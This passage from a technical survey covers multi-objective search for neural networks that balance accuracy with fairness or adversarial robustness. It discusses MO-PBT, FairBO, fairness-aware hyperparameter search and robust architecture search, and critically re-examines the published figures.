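| Accuracy/robustness, CIFAR-100 | 17.90 | 12.06 | 17.44 | 18.13 | 16.98 | 18.65 |

MO-PBT has the highest figure in every row, 1 to 5 percent above the next best method. It also came first when the team added a second fairness measure as a third objective.

Selecting on fairness alone gave mostly inaccurate networks. Selecting on accuracy alone gave poor robustness, and its hypervolume on CIFAR-10 was 30 percent below MO-PBT's. In the fairness tasks, however, selecting on accuracy alone did about as well as random search. One likely reason is that the hypervolume is calculated from every network evaluated during a run, including early ones with a high λ that the search later replaced.

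Plots of all the networks from each run show that the scalarized versions of PBT concentrated their networks in one region, while MO-PBT spread its networks along the whole trade-off. Dushatskiy and colleagues measured this spread as coverage by dividing the plot into 361 narrow sectors fanning out from a corner and counting those that contained a point on the front. On CIFAR-10, MO-PBT covered 9.6 percent of the sectors and MO-ASHA 3.0 percent. MO-ASHA had slightly higher average coverage than MO-PBT only when the objectives were accuracy and fairness (7.4 percent against 7.2 on CelebA, and 7.3 against 6.8 on Adult). Results varied a lot between runs, and most of MO-ASHA's points were worse than MO-PBT's. Random search had the widest coverage on CelebA, at 8.1 percent, so coverage alone is a poor measure of the networks' quality.

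On the CIFAR tasks, MO-ASHA was ahead of MO-PBT at first because it finishes training some networks early, whereas MO-PBT trains all 32 together. Using dominance at all mattered more than the details of the ranking. Crowding distance did only slightly worse than greedy selection, and replacing 10 or 50 percent of the population did only slightly worse than replacing 25 percent.

The team also rescored each validation front on test data and removed the networks that were dominated there. MO-PBT still had the highest hypervolume on every task, but its lead sometimes shrank. On Adult, its advantage over the next best method fell from 0.98 to 0.57 for precision and recall, and from 0.07 to 0.04 for accuracy and fairness.

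### What the ranking leaves to the designer

Pareto ranking keeps fair or robust networks in the population even when they are less accurate than the rest, but it sets no minimum for any criterion. On CelebA, many networks in the population gave every photograph the same label. Such a network treats men and women identically, so its gap is zero. Only a more accurate network that also has a gap of zero can dominate it. Networks with identical scores don't dominate each other, so copies of a useless network can all be in the first front and rank above every network in the second. This may be how so many of them accumulated.

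Dushatskiy and colleagues tried to prevent useless networks with constraint domination, a rule from NSGA-II under which any candidate that meets a constraint dominates any candidate that violates it. They required each network to be more accurate than one that always gives the same answer. This reduced the number of useless networks but barely changed the hypervolume, so they left the rule out of the main experiments. Hypervolume is a poor way to detect useless networks because a useless network at the end of the front adds little area.

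MO-PBT also requires every network in the population to have the same architecture, because it copies weights from one network to another. It can tune penalties and learning rates, but it would need modification to choose between a fast architecture and a slow one. MO-ASHA doesn't have this restriction because it never copies weights.

Among the six networks at the start of this section, B is an attractive final choice. Moving from B to A gains 4 points of accuracy but loses 24 of robustness, while moving to C loses 4 points of accuracy and gains only 2 of robustness. Karl and colleagues call such a point a knee, and a program can search for knees without user input. Users can also state a preference before the search, such as the most accuracy they would give up for one extra point of robustness. This saves training time by focusing the search on the part of the front they care about, but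 it requires them to set the exchange rate that Pareto ranking was meant to avoid.

### When almost nothing is dominated

To see how quickly dominance weakens as criteria are added, suppose each network's scores were random and unrelated to one another. In a population of 32, the average number of networks that no other dominates would be:

| Criteria | Non-dominated networks out of 32 |
|---|---|
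| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 24 |

MO-PBT copies from the eight top-ranked networks. With three criteria, the first front would usually contain more than eight networks, and MO-PBT would use distance to choose which of them to copy. With more than six criteria, even some of the eight networks it replaces would be non-dominated. Real criteria are related, so the actual numbers differ, but the trend is similar. *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) cites a study of artificial test problems in which under 5 percent of solutions were Pareto optimal with two criteria, about 50 percent with seven and over 99 percent with twenty.

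When dominance no longer separates candidates, selection depends mostly on the tie-breaking rule. *GPU-accelerated Evolutionary Many-objective Optimization Using Tensorized NSGA-III* (2025) warns that the search may then favour extreme candidates, excellent on some criteria and poor on others. With many criteria, a large number of candidates can also have a crowding distance of zero, so NSGA-II chooses among them at random. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) proves, for one test problem with four or more criteria, that NSGA-II almost certainly keeps missing a fixed share of the Pareto front unless it runs for an exponentially long time, if the population is only a constant multiple of the front's size.

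Larger populations help. When Dushatskiy and colleagues increased MO-PBT's population from 16 to 32 and then to 64, the hypervolume rose each time, and it rose more with three criteria than with two. A designer can also rank candidates by their contribution to the hypervolume, or give each candidate different weights, as NSGA-III and related methods do in effect by steering candidates towards separate parts of the front. Turning some criteria into limits also helps, because it leaves fewer to rank by.

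### Successors in reinforcement learning

Most recent work on PBT itself concerns how the settings change. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) describes variants that choose new settings by Bayesian optimization instead of at random. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) runs several subpopulations that replace their members at different intervals, which reduces the search's bias toward short-term gains. MO-PBT changes only the ranking, so in principle it could be combined with any of these.

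Training populations on several criteria has become more common in reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy chooses actions and learns from rewards. Adding a criterion does not necessarily reduce performance. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) reports that penalizing variance in the search produced much steadier policies, with average performance as good as before or better.

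*PA2D-MORL* (2026) is the method most similar to MO-PBT. It divides the plot of scores into regions by angle and finds the best few policies in each, meaning those farthest from a bad reference point. It trains a random one of these in a direction that improves the criteria together. Every occupied region gets a place in the next round, so the spread doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule. A dominated policy can also survive if it is among the best in its region.

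*LEMUR* (2026) takes a simpler approach, giving each policy its own weights and adjusting them during training to spread the policies out. On a simulated running robot, fixed weights and randomly drawn weights worked about as well as adjusted ones. At least on that task, having a variety of weights in the population seems to have been enough.

Similar methods are also used with language models. *MOAE* (2026) describes an outer loop around a model whose weights stay fixed. Each candidate is a way of running the model as an agent, including how it plans, when it calls tools and when it stops, and the search keeps the candidates that no other dominates. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses non-dominated sorting in the inner loop. The program sorts a small group of attempts at the same task into fronts, and training makes those in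 the first front more likely. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) instead uses the gain in hypervolume, ΔHV, as part of the reward. One formula it lists, 2 / (1 + e^(−ΔHV)), equals 1 when the front has not improved and approaches 2 as the improvement grows.

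## Fairness as a search objective

A search can satisfy a fairness metric in a way that helps nobody, as MO-PBT showed with its networks that gave every photograph the same label. The designer also has to pick the metric, and researchers have proposed dozens of formal definitions of fairness, some of which conflict.

### What the metrics compare

Most fairness metrics compare how often a model gives each group a particular outcome. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, define three common requirements. For a lender whose model approves or refuses loans, they are:

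- Statistical parity: the model approves the same share of each group, whether or not the applicants would repay.
- Equal opportunity: among applicants who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group. This share is the true positive rate.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and the model also approves the same share of each group among applicants who would default. That second share is the false positive rate.

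A search objective must be a number, so the search uses the size of the fairness violation. For statistical parity, for example, this is the absolute difference in approval rates between two groups, |P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)|. The invented figures below show how two of the requirements can conflict.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
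| Approved, of those who would repay | 480 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 80 (20%) | 140 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 560 (56%) | 380 (38%) |

The model meets equalized odds exactly, but its statistical parity difference is 0.18. When the groups repay at different rates, a model can satisfy both equalized odds and statistical parity only if it approves future defaulters as often as people who would repay, which makes it useless to the lender.

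A fairness metric can also be a ratio, such as the lowest group false positive rate divided by the highest, which equals 1 when all groups have the same rate. Rates of 1 and 2 percent give 0.5, while rates of 20 and 21 percent give 0.95, though both gaps are one percentage point. A ratio therefore penalizes a given gap more heavily when errors are rare.

Rank disparity is a fairness metric for face identification. The system turns each photograph into a point and looks for the nearest other photograph, which should show the same person. A photograph's rank is the number of pictures of other people that are closer to it than the right match, so a correct identification has rank 0. Rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks for men and women.

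### Age and bank-account fraud

In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) searched for models to detect fraudulent bank account applications. Their data covered over 500,000 applications from six months, about 1 percent of them fraudulent. The bank wanted to catch as many frauds as possible while refusing fewer than 5 percent of honest applicants. The added fairness criterion was the ratio of false positive rates across age groups, where a false positive is an honest applicant whom the bank refuses.

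The fitness was a weighted sum:

- fitness = α × recall + (1 − α) × fairness

Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, and fairness is the ratio of false positive rates. At α = 0.5, a one-point gain in either offsets a one-point loss in the other.

The team compared three search methods, each with and without fairness in the fitness: random search; TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization; and Hyperband, which promotes the best candidates in stages, as MO-ASHA does, with more training data at each stage. The fairness-aware version of Hyperband is called Fairband. For each candidate, the searches could choose one of five model types, its settings, and how many honest applications to drop from the training data. Each search had enough compute for 24 full training runs.

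A further version, FB-auto, resets the weight as the search proceeds:

- α = 0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness so far − average recall so far)

If the candidates so far average 40 percent on fairness and 60 percent on recall, α falls to 0.4 and fairness counts for more. The table gives test results averaged over 15 runs. The last column is the fitness at α = 0.5, calculated from the other two.

| Search | Fairness in the fitness? | Recall | Fairness | Fitness at α = 0.5 |
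|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | no | 68.1 | 45.0 | 56.6 |
| TPE | no | 68.5 | 33.7 | 51.1 |
| Hyperband | no | 68.4 | 35.2 | 51.8 |
| Fair random search | yes | 62.6 | 68.6 | 65.6 |
| Fair TPE | yes | 59.2 | 80.0 | 69.6 |
| Fairband | yes | 52.6 | 81.3 | 67.0 |
| FB-auto | yes | 64.0 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

FB-auto's recall was 4.4 points lower than Hyperband's, so it would miss 44 more of every 1,000 frauds, but its fairness was 39 points higher. Hyperband's models refused honest applicants in the least affected age group about a third as often as those in the most affected group. With FB-auto, that ratio rose to about three quarters.

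Fairband gave up still more recall for a much smaller gain in fairness. Relative to FB-auto, it lost another 11.4 points of recall and gained only 7.1 points of fairness, which is a net loss even under Fairband's own equal weighting of the two. It also scored lower than FB-auto at α = 0.5 on the validation data that guided the search, so the fixed weight seems to have made the search itself less effective. Cruz and colleagues designed FB-auto's changing weight partly to make the search explore more widely, which may be why FB-auto did better.

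A search can worsen a criterion that its fitness leaves out. Among the searches without fairness in the fitness, TPE gained 0.4 points of recall over random search, but its fairness was 11.3 points lower, and Hyperband followed the same pattern. On this data, the models with the highest recall seem to treat age groups less equally, and a more effective search for recall finds more of them. The size of this effect is uncertain because the team tested each fair search statistically against its ordinary counterpart but did not test the ordinary searches against one another.

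At any given level of recall, the candidates varied widely in fairness, so giving up a little recall could make a model much fairer. The team also added decision trees trained with a method that directly enforces equal false positive rates. One of these models reached the Pareto front, but FB-auto still selected only LightGBM models, an ordinary type built from many small trees.

### Putting a limit on the gap

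In Cruz and colleagues' method, the weights determine the final level of fairness. A regulator or an employer may instead set a maximum gap, and Perrone and colleagues built FairBO for that case. FairBO is a form of Bayesian optimization with two statistical models, one predicting a candidate's error and the other its unfairness.

Ordinary Bayesian optimization often chooses the next candidate by expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best error so far, counting any worse result as zero. If the best error so far is 16 percent and an untried setting is equally likely to give 15 or 18 percent, its expected improvement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 points. FairBO multiplies this by the probability that the candidate will meet the limit:

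- constrained expected improvement = expected improvement × P(unfairness ≤ ε)

With invented numbers, the choice among three settings might look like this:

| Setting | Expected improvement | Probability of meeting the limit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 points | 10% | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.8 points | 60% | 0.48 |
| Z | 0.3 points | 95% | 0.29 |

The search trains Y next. X has a larger expected improvement but would probably be too unfair, and Z would likely meet the limit but improve little. Until some candidate has met the limit, the search ignores error and picks the candidate most likely to meet it. After that, it measures improvement against the lowest-error candidate within the limit. The limit is a hard constraint on the final choice, so FairBO never returns a model that breaks it. The search may well train such models, though, because a candidate's risk of breaking the limit only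 lowers its score.

The main experiments tuned random forests, which combine many decision trees, and allowed a difference in statistical parity of at most 0.05. On Adult, the census data used in several earlier fairness searches, FairBO reached its best fair model five times faster than random search. In an example run, ordinary Bayesian optimization used its evaluations on accurate but unfair models and found none within the limit. Random search found some, but the best was right only about 76.3 percent of the time, the same as always predicting the more common answer.

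With several limits, FairBO can multiply the probabilities of meeting each one. A candidate with an 80 percent chance of meeting each of three limits would get a factor of 0.51. This treats the metrics as independent, but they are not, because they all come from the same predictions. Perrone and colleagues therefore also describe a simpler option, in which the search records only whether a candidate met every limit. They ran FairBO with a limit of 0.05 on the gap in false positive rates, then added the same limit on the gap in true positive rates, and finally on statistical parity. The selected forests became fairer with each addition and lost relatively little accuracy.

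With linear models and a parity limit of 0.1, FairBO had modestly higher validation errors than FERM, a method that builds the constraint into training: 17.5 versus 16.4 percent on Adult, 19.6 versus 18.5 percent on a German credit dataset, and 30.7 versus 28.5 percent on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending. One would expect FairBO to do worse, because an outer loop can only choose among models that ordinary training produces. Unlike FERM, however, FairBO can be used with any type of model and any of these definitions. Another training-time method, adversarial debiasing, met the limit on Adult with an error of 23.7 percent, no better than always predicting the more common answer.

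The settings that affected fairness most were those that limit how closely a model fits its training data, such as maximum tree depth. Perrone and colleagues suggest that a simpler model is less able to tell the groups apart. But limiting the fit too much makes the model useless, because under an extreme penalty on its weights it ignores its inputs and treats everyone identically.

### Searching for a fairer face recognizer

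FairBO changed training settings. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) asked in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* whether a network's architecture also affects fairness. They trained 29 published architectures with various settings, for a total of 355 runs, on CelebA and VGGFace2, two collections of celebrity photographs balanced between men and women.

Among models with an error below 30 percent, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. These correlations are weak, so a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how equally it treats men and women. They are also positive, so lower error went, if anything, with lower disparity. These networks showed no general conflict between accuracy and fairness like the one in the fraud data.

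The team then built a search space around the Dual Path Network (DPN), the most accurate of the 29. DPN's repeated block has three operations, and the search could pick each from nine options, giving 9³ = 729 architectures. The search also chose the optimizer, learning rate and loss function. The search program, SMAC, used ParEGO's score to combine error with rank disparity, and it trained most candidates only briefly.

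On VGGFace2, the network it found had an error of 3.66 percent and a rank disparity of 0.23. The best standard network, a DPN, had 3.56 percent and 0.27. On these figures neither network dominates the other, though Dooley and colleagues describe theirs as dominating the alternatives. However, the paper gives the DPN's error as 3.98 percent where it reports the four other fairness metrics, and the accuracy gap and error ratio listed there fit 3.98, not 3.56. If 3.98 is correct, the new network does dominate the DPN.

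The claim also depends on the metric. Dooley and colleagues ran two other search methods, MO-ASHA and NSGA-II, on the same problem, and state that SMAC's network dominates the networks those methods found in accuracy and on a range of fairness metrics. It does so on four of the five metrics, but scores worst on the error ratio, |1 − men's error / women's error|. The last two columns show each group's error, which can be estimated from the published figures because the data contain equal numbers of men and women.

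| Search | Error | Rank disparity | Accuracy gap | Error ratio | Men's error | Women's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 3.7% | 0.230 | 3.0 points | 0.582 | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| MO-ASHA | 4.8% | 0.408 | 3.8 points | 0.572 | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| NSGA-II | 13.2% | 0.599 | 8.6 points | 0.491 | 8.9% | 17.5% |

SMAC's network would serve everyone in these photographs better, including the women. It ranks last on error ratio because it makes so few errors that a small gap between men and women is proportionally large. But the ratio does show that the fairest network of the three fails on women more than twice as often as on men, which a rank disparity of 0.23 does not show.

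Both searches used only gender labels, so the team checked whether the networks were also fairer by race and age. For race, it used the RFW dataset and all five metrics. The new networks dominated the standard ones in five of the ten comparisons. In the other five they were only on the Pareto front, which a network can reach through accuracy alone. For age, the team compared accuracy across four age groups. The VGGFace2 network was 80.0 percent accurate, with a gap of 18.8 points between the best and worst groups, while the most accurate standard network was 71.9 percent accurate, with a gap of 22.5 points. The advantage therefore extended to race and age, but a large gap between age groups remained.

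One possible reason is that the new network's features contain less information about gender. A small classifier trained to guess gender from the last layer was right 70 percent of the time for the new network and 86 to 91 percent for three DPNs.

### Improving one metric and losing another

The error ratio was not in SMAC's fitness, and results from other searches are mixed on what happens to metrics that are left out. In *FairRF*, d'Aloisio and Moussa (2026) used NSGA-II to tune random forests on accuracy and statistical parity difference. Each candidate also set the share of training data whose sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, would be switched to the opposite value. They tested eight combinations of dataset and attribute, with 20 runs each, and compared the results with an ordinary tuned forest.

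The parity gap was smaller in seven of the eight cases and the same in the other. The gap in true positive rates, which the search did not use, was smaller in six and larger in two. For sex on the Adult data, the parity gap fell from 0.191 to 0.164 while the gap in true positive rates rose from 0.080 to 0.094. For age in a bank's marketing data, the parity gap fell from 0.196 to 0.183 while the gap in true positive rates rose from 0.126 to 0.137. These increases are smaller than the typical variation between runs. Statistical parity was a fairly good but not reliable stand-in for equal opportunity here.

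Das and Dooley (2023), in *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, also worked with tables of personal data. They searched over neural network depth, width and training settings, and repeated the search with different fairness metrics. The best settings changed with the metric, and each search did best on the metric it optimized or a closely related one. Searching for accuracy alone sometimes gave slightly more accurate networks, but they were much less fair. The simplest type of network often predicted only the more common answer, so the team dropped it from the main experiments. For the rest, the fitness used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so a network that always gives the same answer scores only 50 percent.

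Including several metrics in the fitness function does not guarantee that all of them improve. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (Simões and Correia, 2026) describes a search that chose the training examples, input features and model together. Its fitness function weighted predictive performance at 0.8 and the average of three fairness metrics (statistical parity, equalized odds and ABROCA) at 0.2. ABROCA compares the groups' error rates at every decision threshold instead of only one. The table shows how each metric changed relative to a search for performance alone. Negative figures are improvements in the first three rows and losses in the last.

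| Change in | Adult | Credit card default | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | −4.2% | −30.3% | −28.5% |
| Equalized odds gap | −1.4% | −25.6% | −13.3% |
| ABROCA | +7.6% | −3.8% | +5.1% |
| True positive rate | −4.9% | −28.6% | −19.0% |

ABROCA got worse on two of the three datasets even though the fitness function included it. In an average, a large gain on one metric can offset a loss on another, just as accuracy and latency can offset each other in a weighted sum. Simões and Correia report 14.5 percent more fairness for 9.4 percent less performance, but the changes they list for the individual metrics average to about 10.5 percent more fairness and 11.5 percent less performance.

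Simões and Correia warn that a search could make a model look fair by having it predict "no" for everyone, and they included the true positive rate in the fitness to prevent this. On the credit card data, the rate still fell from 37 to 26 percent (last row of the table). A model that flags fewer people has less room for a gap between groups, so some of the gain in fairness may have come from moving closer to predicting "no" for everyone.

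They also measured the gap between the best and worst treated groups across all combinations of age, race and sex, whereas earlier searches had mostly looked at one attribute at a time. On the Adult dataset, the equalized odds gap was 0.99 out of a possible 1 before the search included fairness and 0.97 afterwards. Some of the groups are tiny, and when a group has only a few people with a positive label, its true positive rate can easily be 0 or 100 percent by chance, which a search can do little about.

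### Skin tone

Two studies searched for image classifiers that are equally accurate on light and dark skin. *MoENAS* (Mecharbat, Marchisio and colleagues, 2025) first tested how well 12 efficient networks detect whether a photograph contains a person. Average accuracy fell from 85.0 percent for the lightest of ten skin tones to 70.9 percent for the darkest. Larger versions of a network tended to be more accurate but less fair, whereas Dooley and colleagues had found no significant link between a network's size and its fairness.

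The search therefore enlarged networks differently, by giving each of nine layers between one and eight "experts", alternative sub-networks that the layer selects from depending on the input. The objectives were accuracy, fairness across skin tones, accuracy in poor light and a small difference between validation and test accuracy, with a limit on the number of weights. The accuracy gap fell from 14.1 to 5.6 points, and average accuracy rose by 4 points. However, these figures are probably too favourable, because they come from the test photographs, and accuracy on those photographs was one of the objectives used to select the network.

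Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset*, searched for networks that distinguish five skin diseases. Their reward combines a weighted sum with a minimum accuracy:

- reward = α × accuracy − β × unfairness, if accuracy reaches the minimum
- reward = −1 otherwise

Unfairness is the sum of the differences between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. With two groups, this equals the gap between their accuracies. The search also chose the share of images showing dark skin in each training batch. The team ran the search with two sets of weights and compared the results with standard networks trained using the same fairness-aware procedure.

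| Network | Light skin | Dark skin | Overall | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 83.0% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 0.158 |
| MnasNet | 76.5% | 61.0% | 76.4% | 0.155 |
| Search with α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 84.4% | 69.2% | 84.2% | 0.151 |
| Search with α = 0.2, β = 0.8 | 79.6% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 0.078 |

The overall figures imply that only about 1 percent of the images show dark skin. A network could misclassify all of them and lose less than a percentage point of overall accuracy, so a search for accuracy alone gives almost no preference to networks that classify them correctly.

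Architecture accounted for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, Sheng and colleagues reduced the unfairness of MobileNetV2 from 0.233 to 0.153 by changing only its training data and loss function. Searching over architectures alone reached 0.176. Combining the search with the data and loss changes gave 0.151, which was hardly fairer than the improved MobileNetV2, but overall accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

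### When a smaller gap helps nobody

MnasNet is slightly fairer than ResNet34 by the unfairness score, but it is about 6 points less accurate for both groups, so neither group of patients would benefit from the switch. Narrowing the gap between groups improves the score equally whether the worse-off group does better or the better-off group does worse.

The full reward includes accuracy, and it ranks ResNet34 above MnasNet at both settings. But a large β can still reward a change that only lowers accuracy. If accuracy on light skin drops by one point and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by about one point, which lowers the reward by 0.2 at α = 0.2. The gap also falls by one point, which raises the reward by 0.8 at β = 0.8. The reward therefore rises by 0.6, although some patients are worse off and none are better off. Only the minimum accuracy stops the search from continuing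 in this direction. The two searches partly show this pattern. The gap was 7.4 points smaller at the setting that favours fairness than at the one that favours accuracy, and 2.6 of those points came from better results on dark skin and 4.8 from worse results on light skin.

Dooley and colleagues combined their VGGFace2 face recognition network with an existing technique that deliberately mislabels some training photographs of the group on which the system does better. Both fairness metrics improved. Rank disparity fell from 0.23 to 0.18 and the error ratio from 0.58 to 0.29. But the published figures imply that the system became less accurate for both groups, with error rising from about 2.2 to 4.1 percent for men and from about 5.2 to 5.8 percent for women. The technique's effect also varied between networks. On CelebA, it cut one network's rank disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 but more than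 doubled that of two others.

Dooley and colleagues raise a broader form of this objection. Police and governments use face recognition for surveillance, and wrong matches have already put innocent Black men in jail in the United States. People could cite a network with a smaller gap as a reason to use the technology more widely, which might harm those the metric was supposed to protect. Dooley and colleagues write that developers should ask whether a fairer system would benefit the people affected, and they decline to endorse face recognition on the basis of their results. But they argue that their method at least avoids the common mistake of applying one definition of fairness to different problems, because experts in the field and in public policy can choose the metric that fits the case and the search will optimize it. They add that the method could serve less contested applications.

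That is a fair answer to the complaint that researchers optimize whichever metric is standard. But even a well-chosen gap can close without either group gaining, because one group does worse. Designers could partly address this by putting the worst-off group's accuracy into the fitness instead of the gap. In the skin-disease table, this would rank ResNet34 above MnasNet and still put the search with the larger β first.

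Cruz and colleagues come closest to measuring a benefit. They estimate that the models FB-auto selected would approve 411 more accounts a month for honest older applicants than Hyperband's would. But the bank's limit on refusals applies to all honest applicants together, so if both sets of models refuse close to the permitted 5 percent, a similar number of honest younger applicants would be refused instead. The bank would also catch fewer frauds with FB-auto's models.

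## Adversarial robustness as a search objective

Unlike fairness, adversarial robustness has a fairly standard definition, but it is very hard to measure. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In most image experiments, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice. Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly even after the most harmful change within that limit. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

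The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the inner loop alters training images to fool the network and then trains it on them. Each attack takes extra gradient computations, which makes training much slower. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images. A search for robust networks needs compute for this training as well as for the attacks used to score each candidate.

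### Why a weak attack misleads a search

Nobody can check every permitted change to an image, so researchers run an attack, a program that looks for a harmful one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, describe several, including these:

- FGSM takes a single step. It changes every colour value by the full amount, in whichever direction increases the network's loss at the original image.
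- PGD takes many smaller steps from a random starting point, recomputing the gradient each time and staying within the limit. PGD-20 takes 20 steps.
- AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and one attack that needs no gradients.

Suppose a network misclassifies an image when one colour value rises by between 3 and 5, but not when it rises by 8. FGSM raises the value by 8 in a single step and misses the error, while PGD with steps of 2 can stop at 4 and find it. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. A search that scores candidates with a weak attack may select networks that defeat the attack without being robust.

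The danger is clearest in ABanditNAS-10, a network from an earlier search for robust designs. In *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) retested it on CIFAR-10. It classified 81 percent of images correctly under FGSM, 51 percent under PGD-20, 46 percent under PGD-100 and 16 percent under AutoAttack. ResNet-18, a common hand-designed network, fell only from 55 percent under FGSM to 43 percent under AutoAttack.

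### Evolution against five attacks

MO-PBT tuned the training of one fixed architecture for robustness, while other searches change the architecture itself. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (Liu and Jin, 2021) presents MORAS, a search for networks that resist several attacks, since a defender can't know which one to expect. MORAS used NSGA-II to minimize error on clean images and error under attack. Running every attack on every candidate would have taken too long, so MORAS tested each network against one attack drawn at random from five: FGSM, FGSM from a random start, PGD with seven steps, BIM (a repeated FGSM), and a set of images altered to fool a different network.

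Raw error rates would favour networks that happened to draw an easy attack. The program therefore used a standardized score, for which lower is better:

- robustness score = (error under the attack − average error) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation came from 18 hand-made networks under the same attack. If those networks averaged 64 percent error under PGD with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate with 60 percent error would score −1.

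The search trained 1,500 networks for 15 epochs each on 10,000 images and scored them on another 2,000. At a robust accuracy of 40 percent, 2,000 images give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so chance affected which networks the search kept. Liu and Jin then trained the selected networks on the full training set for 30 epochs and compared them with networks from two simpler searches.

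| Criteria in the search | Networks | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 83.6% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Accuracy and FGSM | 3 | 81.5–83.3% | 39.7–40.7% | 37.3–37.9% |
| Accuracy and five attacks | 4 | 83.3–84.2% | 38.6–42.6% | 36.2–39.7% |

Under PGD, the four MORAS networks beat the accuracy-only network by 1 point on average, ranging from 2.7 points ahead to 0.8 points behind.

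After 200 epochs of training, the MORAS network that Liu and Jin chose for their final comparison reached 82.8 percent on clean images and 58.4 percent under PGD-50, compared with 83.5 and 48.4 percent for a version of ResNet-18. The tests leave room for doubt about this 10-point lead under attack. The ResNet lost 7 points between FGSM and PGD-50, while the MORAS network lost only 1. The final tests used the same five attacks as the search, plus longer runs of PGD, so they probably wouldn't reveal whether a network had merely adapted to those attacks. One of the five also seems to have malfunctioned. After 30 epochs of training, the networks scored about 74 percent under BIM and 40 percent under FGSM, although BIM takes several steps within the same perturbation limit and should do more damage. About a fifth of the robustness scores in the search came from BIM.

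### A cheap attack and an extra objective

Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, made the search cheaper by scoring candidates with a supernet, which took about two days to train adversarially. Their method, MORAS-SH, gave each candidate three scores:

- its error on a fifth of the clean validation images
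- its error on the same images under FGSM
- a statistical model's prediction of its average clean and attacked error on the whole validation set

The predicted error is a rough guess, but using it as a helper objective keeps more varied candidates in the population. The team used FGSM instead of PGD-7 because it made scoring about eight times faster. After three days of searching, it rescored the surviving networks on all the validation images and fully trained the best 16.

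One of the most robust networks reached 85.6 percent accuracy on clean images and 52.6 percent under PGD-100, compared with 83.9 and 51.5 percent for ResNet-18. Compared with the same search without it, the helper objective raised average accuracy across all trained networks by about 0.6 points on clean images but only 0.1 points under PGD-100.

Two of the finalists had the same score under FGSM, 59.9 percent, but scored 51.6 and 52.7 percent under PGD-100. The gap between attacks was much larger when the team retrained the networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The best MORAS-SH network led RobNet-free, from an earlier robust search, by 20 points under PGD-7 but by 9 under PGD-100. On CIFAR-100, five of the six networks that Liu and colleagues list score below ResNet-18 under PGD-100, although the team describes its networks as consistently more robust than hand-made ones.

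### Following two gradients

Ou and colleagues used gradient descent in the outer loop. Their search, ARNAS, trains the weights of a supernet on attacked images and adjusts the architecture to reduce both the natural loss (on clean images) and the adversarial loss (on images altered by PGD-7). Earlier gradient-based searches added the two losses with a fixed weight. ARNAS uses MGDA to recalculate the loss weights at every step so that the combined gradient is as short as possible.

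Suppose an architecture has two adjustable scores, and the gradients are (2, 0) for the natural loss and (−1, 1) for the adversarial loss. Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the natural loss but leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. The shortest weighted average uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which give (0.2, 0.6), and a small step against it lowers both losses equally. If no step can lower both, the method stops, so it never takes a step that, according to the gradients, would lower one loss by raising the other. However, the designer has little control over where on the Pareto front the method ends up.

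The search space was also new. Conventional spaces repeat one main type of cell throughout the network, while ARNAS can use different cells near the input and output and changes how the number of filters grows through the network. The selected network reached 85.9 percent accuracy on clean images, 55.9 percent under PGD-20 and 52.7 percent under AutoAttack, the best AutoAttack result in the team's comparison.

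The search space accounts for most of this result. With a conventional layout, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 51.8 percent. Allowing a second type of cell raised it to 52.4, and the new filter counts raised it to 55.9. Those filter counts also raise the network's computation to 1.27 billion operations per image, compared with 0.34 to 0.80 billion for the other searched networks, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Switching from a fixed weighted sum to MGDA added 0.9 points of clean accuracy, and Ou and colleagues report a gain in robustness too.

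The three searches differ in how they tested their final networks on CIFAR-10:

| Search | Attack in the search | Strongest attack in the final test | Clean | Under that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORAS | one of five | PGD-50 | 82.8% | 58.4% |
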